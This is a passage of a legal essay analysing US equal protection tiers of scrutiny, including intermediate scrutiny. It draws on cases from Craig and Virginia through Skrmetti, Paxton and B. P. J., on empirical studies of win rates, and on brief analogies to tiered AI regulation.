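In *Skrmetti*, the justices disagreed about whether Tennessee's law classified people by sex. The 2023 law forbids doctors to give minors puberty blockers or hormones to help them live as a sex other than their own, or to treat gender dysphoria, which is distress at a mismatch between a person's gender identity and sex. Doctors may still give minors the same drugs for other conditions, such as unusually early puberty. Three transgender minors, their parents and a doctor sued. The trial judge applied intermediate scrutiny and blocked the ban on these drugs, but an appeals court reversed.

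The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law six to three under rational-basis review. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that it classifies by age and by medical use. He argued that a law does not classify by sex merely because it mentions sex, especially in medicine, where regulators approve some drugs for only one sex. He defined a treatment as a drug together with the condition it is for, so a boy who takes puberty blockers for early puberty and a transgender boy who takes them for gender dysphoria receive different treatments. Tennessee forbids the second treatment to everyone under 18.

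Roberts tested this by supposing the patient's sex were different. A transgender boy, whose sex is female, cannot get testosterone for gender dysphoria. If his sex were male, he still could not get it without one of the diagnoses the law permits. Roberts concluded that the patient's sex did not make the difference.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor reached the opposite result with another example. In it, two teenagers are distressed by unwanted facial hair that makes them look masculine. A Tennessee doctor may prescribe a drug to suppress the hair if the patient's sex is female, but the same prescription is illegal if the patient's sex is male. Roberts replied that changing the patient's sex does not automatically turn a diagnosis of excess hair into one of gender dysphoria, since a male patient might instead have early puberty, which doctors may treat.

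Roberts held the diagnosis constant and asked whether sex still mattered. Sotomayor asked whether it mattered for two patients with the same symptom and the same wish, and she let the diagnosis follow from their sex. Her argument is strongest on the wording of the statute, which permits treatment of an abnormality "inconsistent with the normal development" of someone of the minor's sex. A doctor cannot apply those words without knowing the patient's sex. Roberts's argument is strongest on ordinary medical practice, where a drug may be suitable for one condition but not another.

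Sotomayor also warned that a legislature can describe almost any discriminatory law in neutral terms. A ban on interracial marriage, for instance, forbids people of every race to marry someone of another race. Roberts agreed that such a ban would classify by race however a state worded it, but he denied that Tennessee had disguised a sex classification.

### Are transgender people a protected group?

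The plaintiffs also argued that the law classifies by transgender status and that this should trigger intermediate scrutiny too. Roberts relied on *Geduldig* to reject this argument. Only transgender minors want the drugs for the forbidden purposes, but both transgender and other minors want them for the permitted ones. He concluded that the law classifies by diagnosis rather than transgender status, so the majority did not have to decide whether transgender people are a protected group. Alito saw a strong argument that the law did classify by transgender status, but he thought such a classification should get only the lowest standard.

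Barrett, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, agreed with Alito about the standard and applied the criteria. She wrote that transgender status is not fixed at birth and that some people later return to identifying with their sex. In her view, the group also has no clear boundary because the term covers many different identities. She added that closer review would draw judges into policy on medicine, bathrooms and sports.

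Barrett would also count only discrimination in law, not discrimination by employers or neighbors. Courts can look up old statutes but have no agreed way to measure private prejudice or political weakness. She pointed out that one court had asked whether medical organizations and large law firms supported transgender litigants, while another had counted transgender officeholders.

Sotomayor thought transgender people qualified even if the test required a history of discrimination by law. From 1843 onward, many American cities made it a crime to appear in public in the clothes of the other sex. She also argued that transgender people are no more varied than most racial or ethnic groups, whose members are not always recognizable either. Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined this part of her dissent. The six justices who took a position on the question therefore split three to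 three, although they applied criteria that the Court had used for decades.

### Justice Marshall's sliding scale

The sliding scale Justice Marshall set out in his *Rodriguez* dissent would have made these threshold disputes less decisive. The more objectionable the classification, or the more important the affected interest under the Constitution, the better the reasons the U.S. Supreme Court would have required from the government.

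He argued that the Court was already doing this without admitting it. *Reed* was one of his examples. Another was a 1972 case about a law that let a state recover legal fees from poor defendants without the protections other debtors had. The Court said it was asking only for "some rationality", but it struck the law down even though it accepted that the state had legitimate aims. In a third case, also from 1972, about benefits for children born outside marriage, the Court openly asked both what the state would gain and what rights the law might endanger.

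In the Texas schools case, Marshall gave great weight to education, which 48 of the 50 state constitutions required the state to provide. He tied it to rights that the US Constitution does protect, since schooling affects how well people can speak, understand politics and vote. On his scale, an interest counted for more when it was closely connected to a constitutional right, not only when the harm was greater. He accepted that economic regulation would usually be upheld.

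Powell's majority objected that a variable standard would turn the Court into a "super-legislature". Marshall replied that judges who privately choose which cases deserve special care are more open to that charge than judges who explain their choice. *Cleburne* later supported his claim that the official tiers don't describe everything the Court does.

But the reply only partly answers the objection, because Marshall gave no weights for his two factors and no way to compare them. Two judges could accept his scale and still disagree about almost any law, and a legislature would have even less warning than it gets from the word "important". Judges also have discretion under fixed tiers, but a legislature at least knows that naming sex in a statute will bring closer review.

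High stakes also don't show which side should get the benefit of the doubt. In *Skrmetti*, Tennessee cited the risk of sterility and later regret, and Sotomayor cited the risk of suicide among untreated minors. Roberts treated the medical uncertainty as a reason to defer to the legislature, which left the burden of proof on the law's challengers. Under Marshall's approach, the serious consequences would probably have been a reason to require more evidence from the state.

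### Why the argument moves to the trigger

The choice of standard mattered a great deal in *Skrmetti*. The trial judge had found that Tennessee's law would probably fail intermediate scrutiny, while Roberts held that it "clearly" met the lowest standard. When adjacent tiers differ that much, lawyers on both sides have good reason to focus on which one applies. The Harvard Law Review comment *Skrmetti Beyond Scrutiny* argues that the decision moved the real test to the threshold question of whether a law classifies by sex at all. It calls the result "double deference" because the Court first accepted the state's description of its law as medical and then applied its most lenient standard.

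The reasoning can become circular when a court judges whether a law is fair before choosing the standard. The appeals court in *Skrmetti* declined to apply intermediate scrutiny partly because it thought the law treated both sexes evenhandedly. Sotomayor objected that courts use intermediate scrutiny to find out whether a law is fair, so they cannot skip it because the law already looks fair. Clarke had criticized the appeals courts on much the same grounds before the Supreme Court ruled. Kagan would have decided only that intermediate scrutiny applied and sent the case back, because the medical evidence was disputed and the appeals court had never examined it under that standard.

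The shift has precedents and is incomplete. *Geduldig* and *Feeney* also depended on whether a law classified by sex, and the majority in *B. P. J.*, a year after *Skrmetti*, still applied the intermediate test.

If AI tiers differ greatly in strictness, companies have a similar incentive to argue about which tier a system belongs in instead of how safe it is. Basing the tiers on the stakes would avoid the result in *Rodriguez*, where the Supreme Court applied its weakest review to something as important as schooling. But someone would then have to judge how serious each possible harm is, and Powell objected to that kind of open-ended weighing in Marshall's scale. A fixed list of uses would be easier to apply, but developers could try to describe their products in ways that avoid the list, much as a legislature can write "veterans" instead of "men".

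## Is the middle standard stable, or does it collapse into the others?

Maxwell Stearns, a law professor at the University of Maryland, argues in *Obergefell, Fisher, and the Inversion of Tiers* (2017) that the Supreme Court in effect applies one of the other two standards to sex classifications and calls it intermediate scrutiny. In his view, if a law seems to rest on a real difference between men and women, or to make up for past discrimination against women, the Court upholds it with little more than rational-basis review. If the law seems to rest on an outdated generalization, the Court strikes it down under what amounts to strict scrutiny. On this account, the middle test "does no real work", and two standards would be enough.

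Stearns thinks the official names mislead elsewhere too, and counts five standards in practice. One is a tougher kind of rational-basis review, as in *Cleburne*, under which the Court usually strikes laws down. Another is a relaxed kind of strict scrutiny, under which the Court upheld race-conscious admissions at the University of Michigan's law school in 2003 and at the University of Texas in 2016. A law was therefore more likely to survive relaxed strict scrutiny than tougher rational-basis review. That part of the argument is dated, since the Court rejected race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023, but the claim about sex classifications doesn't depend on it.

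### The 1981 cases

Two rulings from 1981, five years after *Craig*, are good evidence that intermediate scrutiny can shrink to something close to rational-basis review.

In *Michael M. v. Superior Court*, California charged a 17-year-old boy with having sex with a 16-year-old girl, under a statutory rape law that punished only males. The state said the law's purpose was to prevent teenage pregnancies outside marriage. Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices, accepted that purpose with great deference. He reasoned that the risk of pregnancy already deters girls, so a criminal penalty for boys roughly equalizes the deterrents. He also accepted that girls would be less likely to report the offense if they could be prosecuted too. Justice Blackmun supplied the fifth vote.

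Justice Brennan, dissenting, noted that California had not shown that a law punishing both sexes would prevent fewer pregnancies, even though many other states already had such laws. He also doubted the stated purpose, because the statute was first enacted to protect the chastity of girls, whom the law considered unable to consent. Both objections would have been serious under the approach the Court took in *Hogan* and *Virginia*, where it looked for the state's actual purpose and made the state prove that the sex classification served it closely enough.

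In *Rostker v. Goldberg*, the Court voted six to three to uphold a law that registered only men for a military draft. President Jimmy Carter had asked Congress in 1980 to register women too, but Congress declined. Rehnquist, again writing the main opinion, reasoned that the purpose of a draft would be to supply combat troops. Because the law and military policy kept women out of combat, he concluded that men and women were not in the same position. Congress had heard evidence that the armed forces could use about 80,000 women among 650,000 draftees in an emergency, but Rehnquist thought Congress should decide what to make of that evidence.

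The federal government asked the justices in *Rostker* for a more lenient test than the one in *Craig*. The majority declined to refine the test, but gave Congress great latitude because the subject was national defense. It is therefore hard to say how much of the leniency came from the standard for sex classifications and how much from the Court's usual reluctance to overrule Congress on military matters. But Rehnquist examined the hearings and debates to show that Congress had considered the question, which a court applying rational-basis review would not have needed to do.

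Rehnquist had dissented in *Craig*, where he wanted the lowest standard. Five years later he applied the middle standard in a way that came close to the lowest one. The next year, the Court decided *Hogan* by five votes to four and demanded much more of Mississippi. The only change in its membership was that O'Connor, who wrote *Hogan*, had replaced Stewart, who had voted to uphold both of the 1981 laws.

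### The Virginia case and after

In the Virginia Military Institute case, the Court struck down a rule even though it assumed that the state was right about most women. Justice Scalia, dissenting, called this a "de facto abandonment" of intermediate scrutiny and argued that the majority had applied strict scrutiny without saying so. He also complained that the justices were largely free to choose which test to apply in each case.

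Stearns largely agrees about what happened. If the middle standard allows for real differences between the sexes, a few qualified women should not have been enough to defeat the rule. Stearns thinks Ginsburg had to tighten the test to reach her result. In his account, she did this by requiring an "exceedingly persuasive justification", which is closer to "compelling" than to "important", and by ruling out reasons the state had thought of only after someone sued. Rehnquist, who agreed with the outcome but not the reasoning, objected that until *Hogan* in 1982 Virginia had no reason to think it owed women a comparable program.

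Ginsburg later told a law school audience that there was "no practical difference between what has evolved and the ERA", the Equal Rights Amendment that the states had failed to ratify. But five of the six federal appeals courts that had considered whether *Virginia* raised the standard concluded that it had not, according to a count by the legal writer David Bowsher cited in *Constitutional Sex Discrimination* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2004).

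The Supreme Court then retreated. In *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), it upheld a citizenship rule that required more of unmarried American fathers than of unmarried American mothers. O'Connor wrote in dissent that the majority had applied heightened scrutiny in a manner "that is a stranger to our precedents". In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), the Court held a different citizenship rule for unmarried parents unconstitutional, with Ginsburg writing for the majority. Stearns took this as a sign that the test had become stricter again.

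The middle standard has varied, but it probably has not collapsed into either of the others. Courts either uphold a law or strike it down under every standard of review, so having only two outcomes does not make the middle standard redundant. It would be redundant only if courts would have reached the same results by consistently applying one of the other standards. Virginia, however, would have won under rational-basis review, and California would have had great difficulty defending its statutory rape law under strict scrutiny.

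The line that Stearns draws between real differences and outdated generalizations is also not part of either strict scrutiny or rational-basis review. Strict scrutiny doesn't let a state defend a racial classification by pointing to inherent differences between races, while rational-basis review lets a state rely on a generalization that is often wrong. The Supreme Court held in 2000, in a passage that Epstein and colleagues quote, that a state may use age as a proxy even if it "proves to be an inaccurate proxy in any individual case". Stearns has therefore described a third standard, although he offers it as a reason to have only two.

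His complaint about the wording is harder to answer. A judge cannot tell from the words "important" and "substantially related" which differences are real. Mary Anne Case, whose work on proxies the Equal Protection Scholars rely on, reached a similar view. She wrote that the parts of the official test "have rarely been the moving parts" in the Court's decisions, and that one generally has to ask only whether a rule distinguishes between males and females on its face and whether it relies on a stereotype.

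### Counting wins and losses

Individual cases can support almost any view of the standard, so it helps to count them. The Supreme Court has decided too few to count usefully. Epstein and colleagues found only 30 sex discrimination cases under the Equal Protection Clause since 1960, and the Court had rarely changed the standard between cases. State high courts had used all three standards, so the researchers collected all 416 constitutional sex discrimination cases that these courts decided under one of them between 1960 and 1999.

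| Standard the state court applied | Cases | Challenger won | Estimated chance of winning, other factors held at their averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational-basis review | 191 | 36 (19%) | 20% |
| Intermediate scrutiny | 150 | 80 (53%) | 47% |
| Strict scrutiny | 75 | 53 (71%) | 73% |

The article reports that 18.8% of challengers lost under strict scrutiny. That must be a slip, because its own count is 22 losses in 75 cases, or 29%. The table uses the count.

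The last column comes from a statistical model that estimates the choice of standard and the outcome together. A simple comparison could mislead if, for example, liberal judges both preferred strict scrutiny and favored challengers whatever the standard. The gaps between the standards remained after the model accounted for the court's political leanings, whether the challenger was a woman, whether the government was defending the rule, and whether anyone claimed a physical difference between the sexes.

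These figures are the best evidence that the middle standard is distinct. A challenger's estimated chance of winning is 27 percentage points higher than under rational-basis review and 26 points lower than under strict scrutiny, which puts the standard almost exactly halfway between them. But the model has no variable for the year of the decision. No court could have applied the *Craig* test before 1976, so all the older cases fall under the other two standards. Some of the gap between the lowest and the middle standard may reflect judges' changing views about women.

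The same figures suggest that outcomes under intermediate scrutiny are hard to predict. Someone who always guessed the likelier winner would be right about 80% of the time under rational-basis review, 73% under strict scrutiny and 53% under intermediate scrutiny, hardly better than a coin toss. Epstein and colleagues concluded that critics of the middle standard probably have the better case and recommended strict scrutiny for sex classifications.

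Within the 150 intermediate cases, the judges' politics mattered a great deal. In the study's model, a challenger had a 26% chance of winning before the most conservative court and a 71% chance before the most liberal one, a range about as wide as the difference between the lowest and highest standards. Courts also upheld 65% of the classifications that a government defended, but only 33% of the others.

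The study covered twenty Supreme Court cases since *Craig*, and challengers won nine of them, or 45%. None of the four factors tested (the justices' ideology, the presence of women on the Court, the challenger's sex and the government's role) explained the results, but twenty cases are too few to rule much out. The share stays at 45% after adding *Morales-Santana*, where the Court found the rule unconstitutional, and *B. P. J.*, where it upheld the states' sports laws.

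The state figures don't refute Stearns, because one moderate test and an even mixture of a lenient and a severe test can produce the same average win rate. If Stearns is right, and courts decide half of intermediate-scrutiny cases under a disguised rational-basis test and half under a disguised strict one, challengers would win 20% of the first half and 73% of the second. That is 46.5% overall, close to the model's estimate of 47% for intermediate scrutiny.

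But Stearns and Epstein's group can't both be entirely right. If courts cleanly separated laws based on real differences from laws based on stereotypes, a lawyer could usually predict the outcome. A claim of physical difference did affect the results across all 416 cases. Among the intermediate cases, though, Epstein's group singles out the judges' politics and the government's role as predictors. Courts do seem to sort laws as Stearns describes, but judges disagree about where a given law belongs.

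### How strict is strict scrutiny?

The idea that intermediate scrutiny collapses into strict scrutiny assumes that strict scrutiny is itself a fixed standard. *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact* (Winkler 2006) tested this assumption. Winkler searched for every published federal decision from 1990 through 2003 that mentioned strict scrutiny or its usual phrases. He found 459 applications of the standard in final rulings among more than 4,000 results. Courts upheld the law in 137 of them, or 30%, although Gunther had described strict scrutiny as "fatal in fact".

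The survival rate varied with the right at stake. Laws survived in 22% of the free-speech applications and 27% of those involving race and other suspect classifications, but in 59% of those involving religious liberty. The rate varied even more with who had made the rule. Federal measures survived in half of applications, state measures in 29% and local measures in 17%. Prison policies survived in 74%, although most of these were religious liberty cases, where courts were more lenient.

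State courts applying intermediate scrutiny to sex classifications upheld 47% of them. Federal courts applying strict scrutiny in religious liberty cases upheld a larger share of the laws they reviewed. The comparison is rough because the courts and laws differed, but it suggests that a tier's name is a poor guide to how demanding it is in a particular field.

Richard Fallon, in *Strict Judicial Scrutiny* (2007), identifies three versions of strict scrutiny, all described in the same words. The first permits the government to infringe a right only to prevent a catastrophe or something close to it. The second is a search for improper motives, and the third is a balancing test that slightly favors the right. He also says that individual justices vary the test according to how important they think the right is, which is close to what Justice Marshall said the Court did with all its standards.

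In *Virginia*, Ginsburg looked for the state's genuine purpose, so her opinion resembles the second version more than the first. Scalia could therefore be right that she borrowed from strict scrutiny, but it wouldn't follow that every sex classification would fail.

### What win rates leave out

None of these counts measures how much a standard changes what governments do. A state that expects to lose may repeal a law or never pass it, which leaves no case to count. Suppose a state has 100 sex-based rules, 60 of which would fail intermediate scrutiny. If the legislature repeals 50 of those 60 on its lawyers' advice, and challengers sue over every rule that remains, the courts will uphold 40 rules and strike down ten. The 80% survival rate will make the standard look lenient, even though it led to the removal of all 60 rules that would have failed it.

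Legislatures also adapt when courts strike down one kind of law. They look for another way to reach the same goal, and the courts then have to revise their rules. Stearns compares lawmaking to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run just to stay in the same place. The win rate may therefore hold steady even as the laws that reach the courts change greatly.

Litigants' choices also affect the win rate. Winkler mentions George Priest and Benjamin Klein's theory that people settle or drop lopsided disputes, so only close ones go to judgment. If so, plaintiffs should win about half the time under any standard, and we could infer nothing about intermediate scrutiny from its 47% rate. The theory can't fully explain the results, since challengers won only 19% of the rational-basis cases. But it weakens the inference from an even split to an arbitrary standard,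 because people may be litigating the laws whose validity is unclear.

Winkler also counted only published rulings. He suspects that judges are more likely to publish an opinion when they strike a law down. If so, strict scrutiny is milder than it appears in his figures. He did not try to measure how strict scrutiny affects legislators or people deciding whether to sue.

The same difficulty applies to AI regulation. If nearly every high-risk system passes its conformity assessment, the pass rate alone won't show whether the requirements are too easy or companies fixed or abandoned the bad systems beforehand.

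### Vague standards and lower courts

Rehnquist complained in *Craig* that the new test was vague, and the wide difference between conservative and liberal state courts is about what one would expect if he was right. Others with less reason to dislike the result shared his worry. Justice David Souter said at his confirmation hearings that the test was "too loose" to be good protection. In a 1980 brief, before she became a judge, Ginsburg warned that federal judges would keep disagreeing until the Supreme Court adopted strict scrutiny for sex classifications.

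Stevens went further and objected to having tiers at all. He thought the tiers were mainly a way of explaining decisions the Court had reached by a single standard, the duty to govern impartially. If he was right, moving sex from the middle tier to the top would not solve the problem.

In *Tiers of Scrutiny in a Hierarchical Judiciary* (2016), Tara Leigh Grove defends tiers as a way for the Supreme Court to guide lower courts. By the early twentieth century, the Court had more cases than it could hear, and Congress let it choose among them. Since then, the Court has been unable to correct lower courts one case at a time. Grove argues that it needs broad rules, including somewhat rigid standards of scrutiny, to govern the many cases it will never review and to keep federal law reasonably uniform.

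The single duty of impartiality that Stevens proposed may suit nine justices who can discuss each case at length, but it would give a trial judge very little guidance. This matters because lower courts made 447 (97%) of the 459 applications of strict scrutiny that Winkler counted, and the Supreme Court made the other 12.

Grove defends tiers in general, however, and the middle tier guides judges least. Some state courts continued to apply rational-basis review to sex classifications even after *Craig*. Still, courts that applied the middle standard ruled for challengers more than twice as often as courts that applied the lowest one. Requiring an important purpose and a substantial fit seems to have changed the overall pattern of rulings, even though it left much of each decision to the judge.

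Like the Supreme Court, regulators who supervise AI through the companies' own assessments can review only a small share of the decisions made under their rules. Both therefore depend on other people to understand those rules in the same way.

### The middle standard in free-speech law

Courts also use a version of intermediate scrutiny in some First Amendment cases about free speech. In those cases, the government must show that a law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

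The standards also have different triggers in speech cases. Strict scrutiny applies to laws that restrict protected speech because of its content. The middle standard applies to laws that affect speech for reasons unrelated to its content, such as limits on noise in a park. Rational-basis review applies to laws that restrict only speech the Constitution does not protect, such as obscenity or fraud.

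In *The Test That Ate Everything* (2007), the legal scholar Ashutosh Bhagwat argued that this middle standard, intermediate scrutiny, had come to cover much of free-speech law and that the government usually won under it. Courts had once developed separate rules for different problems, including the time and place of demonstrations, symbolic acts such as burning a draft card, and commercial advertising, but in his view these rules had largely merged into one form of intermediate scrutiny. In earlier work on equal protection, which Epstein and colleagues quote, he complained that the Court lacked "any coherent framework" for deciding whether an interest is important enough for a given tier.

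The Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) is the clearest example of a matter moving from the top tier to the middle one. The case concerned a 2023 Texas law that requires commercial websites to check that visitors are at least eighteen if more than a third of the site's material is sexual and harmful to minors. Visitors can prove their age with government identification or transaction records. A site that breaks the law risks a penalty of up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if minors see the material as a result. At least 21 other states have similar laws.

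Companies that run pornographic websites, their trade association and a performer sued. Everyone agreed that adults have a constitutional right to see at least some of this material and that Texas may keep it from children. The courts disagreed about everything that followed:

- The trial judge applied strict scrutiny, because the law restricts material that adults may see on the basis of its content. He blocked the law, partly because Texas could have encouraged parents to install filtering software on their children's devices.
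- The appeals court applied rational-basis review, because it saw the law as a rule about what children may see. It allowed the age checks.
- The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law by six votes to three.

Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that a state's power to keep such material from children includes the power to require proof of age. Adults have a right to see the material but not to avoid proving their age, so he considered the burden on them incidental. The majority rejected the lowest standard because that burden is still real. It rejected the highest, strict scrutiny, because it thought that standard is effective only if hardly any law survives it, and applying it here would put even traditional age checks in shops in doubt.

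That description fits the Supreme Court's record better than the lower courts'. In the period Winkler studied, the justices upheld only one law under strict scrutiny before 2002, while the federal courts as a whole upheld 22% of the speech restrictions they reviewed under that standard.

Justice Kagan, dissenting with Sotomayor and Jackson, thought strict scrutiny clearly applied because the law makes it harder for adults to see speech they have a right to see, and does so because of its content. "Case closed", she wrote, as quoted by Howe (2025) in *Court allows Texas’ law on age-verification for pornography sites*. But she thought such a law "might well pass" strict scrutiny, according to an excerpt in Ballotpedia's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*.

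Strict scrutiny would also have required Texas to show that it had chosen the least restrictive way to protect children. Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech* explains that Kagan wanted the state to meet this requirement. Under the middle standard, Texas could keep its method even if another would have protected children equally well while burdening adults less.

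The majority and the dissent may therefore have disagreed less about this law than about how to keep strict scrutiny strict. Kagan was prepared to uphold a good law under strict scrutiny. The majority feared that doing so would weaken the test, so it applied an easier one. A middle tier gives courts that option, which can keep the top tier strict while reducing the number of laws subject to it.

How far this will spread is uncertain. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), an article in the *Cato Supreme Court Review* by one of the challengers' lawyers, argues that the ruling covers only material that is harmful to minors. The majority also applied a standard one tier higher than the appeals court had, although Texas won under both.

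The middle tier can also lose cases to the tiers above and below it. In 1990 the Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a federal program that favored minority applicants for broadcasting licenses. Five years later it overruled that decision and required strict scrutiny for all racial preferences. In *Skrmetti*, it applied rational-basis review, the tier below, instead of intermediate scrutiny.

### Distinct on average, uncertain in each case

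Intermediate scrutiny produces distinct results, at least for sex classifications. *Craig* and *Virginia* would very likely have gone the other way under the lowest standard. In the state cases, results under the middle standard differ from those under both the lowest and the highest, and the differences remain after accounting for politics and the type of challenger. In *Paxton*, the middle standard led to the same result as the lowest one, but in a field where it has a different trigger and a different formula. *Paxton* is evidence that judges can use a middle tier to avoid the top one, even if the words of the test stay the same.

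The intermediate standard does much worse on predictability. Lawyers can predict that the government will have to defend a law that classifies openly by sex, and that convenience will not be enough to justify it. A rule about pregnancy will have better prospects than one about women's preferences. For a law between those two, the outcome may depend as much on which judges hear the case as on the evidence.

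## Must a rule be right for each person, or only on the whole?

A rule can serve its purpose for most of the people it covers and still be wrong about a few of them. The word "substantial" in the test for intermediate scrutiny leaves open what a court should do for those few. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court answered that question in *West Virginia v. B. P. J.*, decided together with an Idaho case, *Little v. Hecox*. It held, six to three, that a state whose rule fits well enough in general does not have to make exceptions for the people it doesn't fit.

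### Two laws and a narrow claim

Idaho passed its Fairness in Women's Sports Act in 2020, and West Virginia passed its Save Women's Sports Act in 2021. Both reserve girls' and women's school teams for biological females, and 25 other states have similar laws. West Virginia already had separate teams for each sex, but since 2016 it had let transgender students play on the team that matched their gender identity if their school decided that competition would stay fair. An opposing school could appeal to a state athletic board, which would consider the student's age, experience, size, strength and speed. The 2021 law ended that procedure, although the trial judge found no record of any transgender person having played school sports in the state.

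B. P. J., a transgender girl, was about to start sixth grade when her principal told her mother that she could not join the girls' cross-country and track teams. She took puberty blockers and later estrogen, so she never went through male puberty. Lindsay Hecox, a student at Boise State University, did go through male puberty and began taking hormones in college. In Hecox's case, lower courts blocked Idaho's law. In B. P. J.'s case, the West Virginia trial judge ruled for the state, but an appeals court sent her equal protection claim back because nobody had resolved whether she had a physical advantage. Court orders let her compete in the meantime, and she won a state high school championship in the girls' shot put, though one win doesn't show whether her sex gave her an advantage.

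The two athletes accepted most of the states' case. They agreed that schools may keep separate teams because males generally have physical advantages, and even that a girls' team may turn away a boy who is no stronger or faster than the girls on it. They objected only to the exclusion of transgender girls who had taken puberty blockers or hormones, which they argued remove the advantage that justifies the rule. Lawyers call this an as-applied challenge, a claim that a law is invalid for a particular person or subgroup even if it is valid in general.

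### Why the majority refused an exception

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, took his main rule for judging fit from *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), a free-speech case about a city bandshell. The city made performers use its own sound technician because some groups had brought inexperienced technicians or too little amplification. The group that sued had plenty of amplification, but it lost. The Court said that a regulation's validity depends on "the relation it bears to the overall problem" and not on how much it helps in an individual case.

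Kavanaugh called the athletes' claim "a backdoor argument for strict scrutiny". If a state had to exempt everyone its reasons did not cover, the classification would have to match its purpose almost exactly, as strict scrutiny requires.

Kavanaugh did allow that a law may fit too loosely if the state's reasons do not apply to an "especially large subclass" of the people it covers. He did not say how large that is, and whether a subclass seems large depends on which group a court compares it with. Transgender girls who have had treatment are a tiny share of all males. But West Virginia already kept boys who identify as boys off girls' teams, so its new law changed the rules only for transgender girls, and the treated athletes could be a large share of that group. Hecox's lawyers had urged the appeals court to count this way, but Kavanaugh counted all males, which made the subclass small.

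In *The BPJ Majority Adopts the Bostock Dissenters' Methodology* (Dorf on Law), the law professor Michael Dorf raises a related problem. The majority, following *Skrmetti*, said the laws do not classify by transgender status, and that even if they did, they would survive intermediate scrutiny for the reasons it had already given. Dorf replies that the second claim does not follow, because if the laws classify by transgender status, the relevant group is transgender athletes, and a good fit for males in general is little evidence of a good fit for them. He accepts that a blanket rule might still pass, perhaps because the athletes' advantages vary too unpredictably, but a court would need facts to know that.

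Kavanaugh also objected on practical grounds that judges would have to work out how a treatment had affected each athlete and then compare that athlete with others in the same sport. He asked whether a boy who identifies as male but is no taller, stronger or faster than the typical girl would also deserve an exemption. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that the states want to remove the advantage that comes with being male, not every advantage. A short boy still has that advantage, and B. P. J. says she does not.

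Her answer works less well for a boy whose puberty is late. In a brief supporting the states, the conservative women's organization Concerned Women for America and the evangelical aid charity Samaritan's Purse said that about 5% of boys have delayed puberty. The appeals court in the Idaho case had estimated that between 0.6% and 1.8% of Americans are transgender. A 14-year-old boy who has not yet had the usual male levels of testosterone could make much the same physical argument as B. P. J., although his condition is normally temporary.

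Part of the majority's reasoning applies only to sport. Kavanaugh wrote that in ordinary jobs and education the government may often have to treat a person without regard to sex. He thought sport was different because places and medals are limited. Sotomayor pointed out that everyone who tried out for the girls' cross-country team at B. P. J.'s school made it. That answers the concern about places on the team but not about medals.

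### Two unmarried fathers

Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, agreed that B. P. J. had no claim under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. On equal protection, they would have sent her case back to the trial judge to find out whether athletes like her keep an advantage. Sotomayor took no position on the answer and said West Virginia might well win. She relied mainly on two cases about the same New York adoption law.

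Abdiel Caban and Maria Mohammed lived together for about five years and raised two children. After they separated, Mohammed married another man, and she and her new husband applied to adopt the children. New York let an unmarried mother block an adoption by refusing her consent, but an unmarried father had to show that the adoption was not in the child's best interests. The law's defenders said that mothers are usually closer to their children and that unmarried fathers are often hard to find.

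In *Caban v. Mohammed* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled for Caban by five votes to four. His relationship with the children, then aged four and six, was "fully comparable" to their mother's, and the state had no trouble finding him. Justice Powell wrote for the majority that New York could still deny a veto over adoption to a father who had never come forward to help raise his child.

Jonathan Lehr visited his daughter in the hospital when she was born but never lived with her or supported her. When she was two, her mother's husband adopted her. Lehr could have ensured he was told about the adoption beforehand by mailing a postcard to a state register of men who claimed to be fathers, but he hadn't. The Supreme Court rejected his claim in *Lehr v. Robertson* (1983) because the Constitution does not prevent a state from giving two parents different rights when only one has had a real relationship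 with the child.

Sotomayor read *Caban* and *Lehr* together to mean that New York could not use its law against involved fathers but could use it against uninvolved ones, and she saw B. P. J. as asking for the same kind of distinction. Kavanaugh replied in a footnote that the Court had used Caban's story only to illustrate how broad the law was. He conceded that the justices in *Lehr* had described *Caban* as something like an as-applied ruling, but he thought that description was wrong.

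*Caban* offers some support to both sides. Powell condemned the "undifferentiated distinction" between all unmarried mothers and all unmarried fathers, and said the case "illustrated" the poor fit. But he also identified the fathers to whom the state could still deny a veto. If he had struck the law down for everyone, Lehr would have had a much stronger claim four years later. Sotomayor therefore has the better account of the two cases. Dorf agrees with her about the precedents and calls the majority's footnote inadequate, although he understands the worry about strict scrutiny.

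The majority's position in *B. P. J.* also resembles one that Justice Stevens took in his 1979 dissent in *Caban*. He dissented partly because Caban had not shown that the law treated enough fathers unjustly to make it invalid. A challenger now has to show something similar under the majority's proviso about large subclasses.

Sotomayor limited her argument to "readily identifiable, discrete subclasses" and did not want an exemption for every unusual person. She would have let a state refuse an exemption that endangered the state's purpose or perhaps cost too much to administer. A state could also require the athlete to prove that she belonged to the subclass. Her approach is still easier for a state to satisfy than strict scrutiny, which would bar it from using the trait at all if another method would achieve the same purpose.

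### A chance to prove an exception

The Equal Protection Scholars, who supported the athletes, drew from the cases a more general rule that intermediate scrutiny sometimes lets a law presume that the sexes differ, but people must ordinarily be able to show that the presumption is wrong about them. They found the clearest evidence for this rule in two cases about children born abroad to unmarried parents, one of whom was American.

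The law in *Nguyen v. INS* (2001) required more of fathers than of mothers, but a father could meet the extra requirement by legitimating the child, acknowledging paternity under oath or getting a court order. The Court called this burden "minimal" and upheld the law. In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), a father needed up to ten years of earlier presence in the United States, while a mother needed one. A father without enough years could not make up the difference with an oath, however close he was to his child. The Court struck that rule down and distinguished *Nguyen* partly on this ground.

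The facts of *Nguyen* complicate the scholars' position, however. The government wanted to ensure that citizenship followed a real tie between parent and child. Nguyen had that tie, since he had lived with his American father in the United States from the age of five to twenty-two and a DNA test had confirmed that they were related. Yet the Court applied the citizenship rule against him and said that a law need not achieve its purpose "in every instance". The scholars reply that his father had easy options and did not use them. If so, their own rule is narrower than it first sounds, because it gives people a fair chance to qualify at some point but no new hearing each time the law turns out to be wrong about someone.

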